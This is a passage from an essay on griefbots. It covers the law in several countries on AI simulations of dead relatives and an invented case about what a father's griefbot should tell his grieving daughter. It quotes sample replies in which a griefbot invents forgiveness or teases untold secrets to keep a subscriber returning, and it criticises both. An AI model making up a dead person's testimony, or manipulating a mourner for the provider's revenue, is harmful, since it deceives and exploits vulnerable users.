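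One objection to it is that it may have harmed the people it was supposed to help. By taking griefbots away in ten days, the platform risked causing dependent users the second loss that critics of griefbots fear, and it deprived other users of something harmless. Users who moved to smaller apps may now have less protection than before. The measures also don't make emotional dependence a separate item in the safety assessment, so regulators must infer it from things like hours of use.

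These objections are stronger against the way the rule took effect than against its purpose. The regulator could have stated that adults may keep existing personas of dead relatives while providers add warnings and an easy way to leave. It could also have required providers to give at least several months' notice before closing them. Neither change would have weakened the protection of children, which was the part that parents welcomed.

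### Daniel's griefbot under each set of rules

In the earlier example, Daniel made a griefbot of his mother, Irene, from the messages she had sent him. She never agreed to it. Suppose the griefbot works only in text, and he runs it on his own computer and shares it with nobody. People already do something similar. *AI“复活”逝者要有清晰边界* (2026), a Chinese commentary on AI revival of the dead, describes how Xue Hanlin, a graduate student in AI at Peking University, built an agent of his father five years after his father died. It took him a little over three hours.

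| Rules | Private text chat | Realistic video avatar that Daniel publishes |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably lawful, since nobody else learns anything about Irene | Relatives can sue if it harms her name, likeness, reputation or privacy; the draft rules would require a label |
| California and New York | Outside the laws on replicas | Still outside, unless Irene's likeness had commercial value |
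| NO FAKES bill | Outside | Would need permission from whoever inherits the right |
| GDPR | No protection for Irene; Daniel's household use is exempt | No protection for Irene in most countries; living people she mentioned can object |
| Danish proposal | Outside | Would need consent until fifty years after her death |

The law nearly everywhere therefore lets Daniel talk to the private griefbot, whichever moral theory of consent is right. The companion laws don't change this, because they put duties on providers, and Daniel made the griefbot himself and is its only user. If he used a commercial service instead, the provider would have to give him the disclosures and warnings, but it would have few duties to Irene. Lindemann's proposal to treat griefbots as medical devices would also regulate the provider to protect the user.

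The law matters more when Daniel shares the link and the griefbot tells Irene's sister about the cancer Irene had kept secret. The replica laws in California and New York still don't apply, because a secret isn't a likeness and the griefbot has no face or voice. The GDPR could protect the secret only in a country that extends it to the dead, as Denmark does for ten years after death. Even there, Daniel could argue that sharing the griefbot with his aunt is still household use.

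China protects a dead person's privacy, so Daniel may have infringed Article 994. But if Irene was a widow, her parents are dead and Daniel is her only child, then only Daniel, who made the griefbot, can sue over it. Irene's sister can't, because other relatives have a claim only when there is no spouse or child.

A written refusal from Irene would help less than she might expect. In France, she could have directed companies to erase her data, but the messages on Daniel's phone would remain. In California, she could have left the rights in her likeness to her sister if it had been worth money, but she was a retired piano teacher and it was not. In China, a refusal would make it easy to show that Daniel acted without authorisation, but only he could bring the case.

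## How should a griefbot behave when its aims conflict?

In most places the law lets a daughter talk to a griefbot of her father, but it doesn't settle what the griefbot should tell her. In an invented case, Grace was working in Singapore when her father, Leonard, went into hospital in Leeds with heart failure. The doctors expected him to live for months. She booked a flight home, but he died two days before it left. Two years earlier he had set up a griefbot of himself with a commercial service, and Grace had agreed to use it. His only instruction about how it should treat his family was "Keep their spirits up."

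A year after the funeral, she asks the griefbot, "Did you forgive me for not being there?" None of Leonard's messages mentions her absence. The closest is from 2019, when she missed his seventieth birthday because of work and he wrote, "No harm done. Work's work." His sister, Joyce, sat with him in hospital, but her memories of that week aren't in the archive.

### Five replies to Grace

| Target | Reply it favours |
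|---|---|
| Leonard's recorded wishes | "Don't you go fretting over that, love. Now, what have you been baking?" |
| The truth | "He left no message about it. When you missed his seventieth birthday he wrote, 'No harm done. Work's work.' That doesn't tell us how he felt in hospital." |
| What Grace wants now | "Of course I forgave you. There was nothing to forgive." |
| Her long-term welfare | "He didn't leave an answer, and I won't make one up. Joyce was with him that week. Have you asked her what he talked about?" |
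| Continued subscription | "Of course I did. There's a lot I never told you about that week. Come and talk to me tomorrow." |

All five targets would allow the griefbot to reply gently and to quote the birthday message, which is kind, true and in Leonard's own words. For some people that would be enough. None of the targets gives the griefbot a reason to tell Grace that her father was angry, but they conflict over whether it should say yes.

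"Yes" may well be true, since plenty of fathers would forgive a daughter who had already booked her flight. But the griefbot would be presenting a guess as Leonard's own testimony, as Luke's griefbot did with the Christmas calls. Forgiving is also something a person does, so even a perfect prediction that Leonard would have forgiven Grace if she had asked wouldn't mean that he did.

His instruction doesn't settle the matter either. He presumably wrote it with ordinary sadness in mind, and someone who asks a friend to cheer up his children doesn't usually want the friend to invent his last thoughts.

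The hardest thing to judge is which reply would be best for Grace in the long run. One woman in the study by Manning and colleagues said of her first-person conversation, "it just feels like I'm getting the closure I needed so bad." Another participant worried about her brother, who was still asking months after a death how the dead woman could have done this to him. She thought he could get addicted to trying to work it out, and that "no answer would ever be enough." A false "yes" might do Grace good if it let her stop asking. If she came back every night to hear it again, the reply would not have helped her, even though the provider would still be collecting her subscription.

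Sending Grace to Joyce has risks too, because Joyce might remember that Leonard asked for Grace every day. But Joyce was there, and she can see how Grace takes the answer.

### What the published proposals leave open

The recommendations in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* mostly concern how people start and stop using a griefbot. Leonard's griefbot largely meets them, since he and Grace are both adults and both consented. In most cases, Hollanek told a Polish news agency, nobody can obtain consent from the dead (Polskie Radio, 2025). The service would also have to explain to Grace that the griefbot isn't conscious and warn her of the psychological risks before she began, much as broadcasters warn people with photosensitive epilepsy about flashing images.

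Grace could read and understand all of this and still take "Of course I forgave you" as news about her father. The recommendations don't cover what a griefbot should do when it has no answer. The University of Cambridge says they would stop the provider from advertising through Leonard, but "Come and talk to me tomorrow" isn't an advertisement. The recommendation to prompt relatives to think about the dead person's wishes could help, though. A service could similarly ask people like Leonard, "What should the griefbot do if your family asks about something you never told them?"

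Spitale and Germani come closer to settling how a griefbot should reply. Their taxonomy classifies griefbots by time of creation, consent, data source, type of interaction, closeness of imitation, disclosure that they are artificial, purpose, access, control, and autonomy. They set conditions for all of these except the type of interaction. An acceptable griefbot results from a decision the person made while alive, uses only material they agreed to, makes its artificial nature unmistakable, serves remembrance or grief support, stays private, is controlled by the heirs, and doesn't simulate new memories.

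The last condition rules out both "Of course I forgave you" and the promise of untold stories, but it doesn't make clear whether the griefbot may infer anything from the birthday message or how it should phrase a refusal. Their proposals about control could also undo the protection. They want heirs to be allowed to revise the griefbot, and suggest that families might have a veto over what it says. But Grace is an heir, so she could revise it to say yes. Spitale and Germani would give companies duties like those of a trustee, to protect the dignity of the dead and the interests of users. A trustee could reasonably refuse Grace's revision, but they don't say whether a company should.

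### Labels, refusals and the third person

A provider could label each statement about Leonard as recorded, inferred or invented. The first two labels would work as in the earlier example of Alun's griefbot. The "invented" label makes sense only when the user has asked for fiction, because if the software can detect that a memory is made up, there is no good reason to show it to someone who asked a factual question.

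The labels would make the chatbot less comforting for Grace, but a provider could reduce this effect by showing them only on claims about what Leonard did, thought or felt. Hiding the labels behind a button would be a mistake, because people rarely check a statement they are relieved to hear.

There is little evidence that mourners would heed labels. In the road-sign experiment described earlier, telling people that an AI had written a summary didn't make them less likely to accept the summary's error. That label applied to the whole text, and one attached to a particular sentence might work better. But Manning and colleagues found that participants often noticed a wrong detail and carried on because the conversation gave them what they had come for. Grace might likewise notice a label and carry on.

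Declining to invent an answer protects her more directly than labeling an invented one, because she could overlook the label. But she may hear the refusal as a "no", especially if it comes in her father's voice. The griefbot therefore has to explain that Leonard left no message about her absence, and that this isn't a sign that he blamed her.

Refusals can also reveal secrets. If a griefbot declined to answer only when the archive contained something hurtful, Grace could infer that from a refusal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses the same problem with confidential instructions. When a user tries to guess them, the model should refuse whether or not the guess is right, so that the refusal reveals nothing. A griefbot could likewise decline all questions about private grudges if Leonard had asked it to keep them secret. It should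 say "he left no message about it" only when that is true.

Mourners may tolerate refusals better than providers fear. The user whose griefbot said it could hug her only "in emptiness" was moved by the reply. But when replies went badly wrong, some participants in the study by Manning and colleagues took a break, changed the subject or withdrew. Nobody seems to have tested how mourners react to a plain "I don't know" about something that matters to them.

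Third-person mode makes a refusal sound more natural, as Tom's question to his grandfather's griefbot showed, but it doesn't stop the model from making things up. "He forgave you before the end" would be as unfounded as the first-person version. One third-person reply in Manning and colleagues' study said that a participant's grandmother "might have" spoken with a slight shake of the head and a softness in her voice. The participant found this true to character, though the model had guessed it.

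The third-person version reduces comfort more for some people than for others. One man disliked hearing from a "representative" of his grandfather, "someone I barely even know," and another found the third-person version less scary but "a little inhuman." A third participant, however, said it had given her the only emotional moment of the session. Many participants ignored the framing and spoke to the narrator as their relative, so a provider can't rely on it to keep Grace at a distance. Participants liked the idea of switching between modes, using the first person for closeness and the third for control. Leonard's griefbot could chat about bread as Leonard and change to the third person for questions about what he felt. The change would be abrupt, but it would show Grace which kind of answer she was getting.

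### Limits on time and on action

A time limit could stop the conversations from taking over Grace's evenings. But neither a time limit nor the break reminders that some laws require would help much with her question, because it takes only ten seconds to ask. A better limit would apply to the question itself. The griefbot could give the same honest answer each time and, after she had asked several times, gently point out that she keeps returning to it.

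A session limit that cut her off while she was distressed could make her feel that her father was sending her away. OpenAI instructs its models never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user needs emotional support. The limit should therefore let the conversation reach a natural pause, and the griefbot shouldn't use the last minutes to ask her to stay.

If Leonard and Grace had agreed at the start that the first-person conversations would stop after eighteen months, Grace would never have to decide to switch her father off. His messages could remain. The date might fall in a bad week, so she should be able to postpone it, preferably on an ordinary settings page where nothing speaks in his voice. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska compare their proposal to retire disused griefbots to Google's deletion of accounts inactive for at least two years. That would suit an abandoned griefbot, but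 a mourner who stayed away for two years because she was coping well might be upset to find it gone.

Hollanek has suggested marking a griefbot's retirement with a ceremony such as a digital funeral. This could give Grace the goodbye she missed, but it could also encourage her to think that the software was Leonard and that she is burying him again. A gathering where the family reads his real messages aloud would avoid that.

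The evidence for limits and endings comes mainly from what people fear will happen without them. Manning and colleagues' participants worried most about contact that never ended, and one man, who had taken part in one session, doubted that he would like who he would become after months of use. No one knows whether people with these fears would keep to a limit after six months.

A provider can keep a griefbot from acting in Leonard's name by not connecting it to a bank account or an email address, so this limit doesn't depend on anyone's self-control. It also takes little comfort away from Grace. If Leonard had left money for the griefbot to give to whichever relatives it predicted he would want to help, a guess about whether he forgave Grace could decide whether she got any. An order for flowers on her birthday that he chose and paid for himself is harmless because there is nothing for the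 griefbot to predict. For anything larger, the griefbot could draft a suggestion for a living executor to approve or reject.

### What OpenAI's rules say

A provider that builds on a general-purpose model also has to follow the model developer's rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid impersonation, using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity," and automating high-stakes financial or legal actions without human review. The last rule would bar a griefbot from giving away Leonard's money on its own judgement.

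The policies don't mention the dead. Leonard consented and Grace isn't confused, so her griefbot seems to comply. A text griefbot of someone who never consented might comply too, as long as its only user knew what it was. An avatar that hid a son's death from his mother plainly would not comply.

OpenAI has been stricter about video. After the actor Bryan Cranston and his union complained about its video generator Sora, the company promised in October 2025 that individuals could determine "how and whether they can be simulated" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). People who upload someone's picture to make a video must attest that the person has consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. A widow can't truthfully attest to this unless her husband agreed before he died.

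Dead people get protection mainly when someone powerful complains on their behalf. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected. But many of the dead have no well-resourced estate to represent them, as generative AI expert Henry Ajder pointed out when quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating disrespectful Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes*.

The Model Spec contains an example very close to Grace's question. A man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should say that forgiveness is personal and can't be predicted, and offer to talk about what he can do next. It should not say it is sure she will forgive him, because that would be a white lie to reduce his anxiety. Grace has a stronger case for comfort because, unlike him, she can't ask the person whose answer she wants. But that also makes her less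 likely to find out that a reassuring answer was wrong.

It is less clear that the example applies to a griefbot. OpenAI lets a provider or user override the default of honesty, but only with an explicit instruction. Under the spec, models should also go along with role-play, and a made-up statement isn't a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. A provider could argue that everything a simulated father says is role-play. Grace could reply that she was asking a real question about a real man, and that an instruction to speak as Leonard isn't an instruction to lie about him. Her reading seems better, but the spec doesn't address griefbots.

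Two other rules give providers less freedom. A model may not engage in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human ones, and neither the provider nor the user can override this. When a model speaks aloud, it should use only a preset voice, so Leonard's cloned voice would have to come from another company's software. These rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and it acknowledges that the models don't yet fully follow them.

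### Ranking the aims

One way to combine the five targets is to rank them. If truth came first, followed by Leonard's wishes, Grace's welfare, her wants and finally revenue, the griefbot would tell her that he left no answer, as cheerfully as honesty allowed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to know how models are meant to behave and what trade-offs they make. Publishing the ranking would give people that information, and Grace could object if the griefbot put revenue ahead of her.

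The Model Spec also has a fixed order, but it ranks the sources of instructions rather than the aims. OpenAI's rules come first, then the provider's, then the user's. This suits a griefbot badly, because the provider outranks Grace, and Leonard has no rank. The spec gives no authority to quoted text or to documents that a search tool retrieves, so his "Keep their spirits up" would count only if the provider copied it into its own instructions.

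Any strict ranking of aims also lets a tiny gain in a higher aim outweigh a large loss in a lower one. Suppose Leonard once wrote in anger that Grace thought only of herself. If truth comes first and means telling her everything relevant, the griefbot should include that in its reply. A more sensible rule would require only that it not mislead her, but truth would then be a limit on how the griefbot pursues its other aims rather than an aim to pursue as far as possible.

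That is the idea behind setting minimum conditions and letting the user decide the rest. For Grace, the conditions might be that the griefbot never presents made-up claims about what Leonard did or felt as fact, never tries to keep her talking for the provider's benefit, lets her leave easily, and can't act in his name without a living person's approval. Within those limits, she could choose first or third person, a voice or plain text, and whether to hear guesses.

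Her hardest request would be, "I know you aren't him. Just say it." She would no longer be asking for information, so the reply wouldn't have to deceive her. The griefbot could agree to act out the scene, make clear that the words are hers and not evidence about her father, and then say them. The provider should keep the scene out of the griefbot's saved memory, or the griefbot might repeat it months later as something Leonard said. The scene could still affect Grace's own memory in the way Ward describes.

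Even if a griefbot must meet minimum conditions, someone still has to decide what they are, and they can conflict. The Model Spec tells the model to default to inaction when its highest rules conflict. That is sensible when the model is about to transfer money. But if Grace wrote that she wanted to die because her father had never forgiven her, silence could be the worst response. The griefbot should stop simulating her father and help her reach a crisis service, which it could do without inventing his forgiveness.

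The remaining option is to weigh the aims afresh each time. Suppose a false "yes" would bring Grace relief worth b, and there is a probability p that she later realises it was invented, which would do harm h. Counting only her welfare, the lie is worth telling if

b > p × h

If the harm would be three times the relief, p has to be below 1/3. A griefbot that has only its chats with Grace to go on can't tell whether p is 0.2 or 0.5, and its provider profits from assuming that she will never find out.

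Weighing the aims case by case works best where fixed rules seem heartless. If Grace herself had only a few days to live, p would be close to zero, and the relief of hearing that Leonard forgave her might be the last good thing to happen to her. Minimum conditions would still forbid the griefbot to tell her this as fact. She would lose some comfort, though less than it seems, because Joyce could sit beside her and say, "I'm sure he did." A provider serving thousands of mourners can't reliably pick out the few for whom the lie would be harmless, so minimum conditions seem the safer choice for invented testimony. The griefbot can use case-by-case judgement for smaller matters, such as whether to mention Joyce tonight or wait until Grace asks again.
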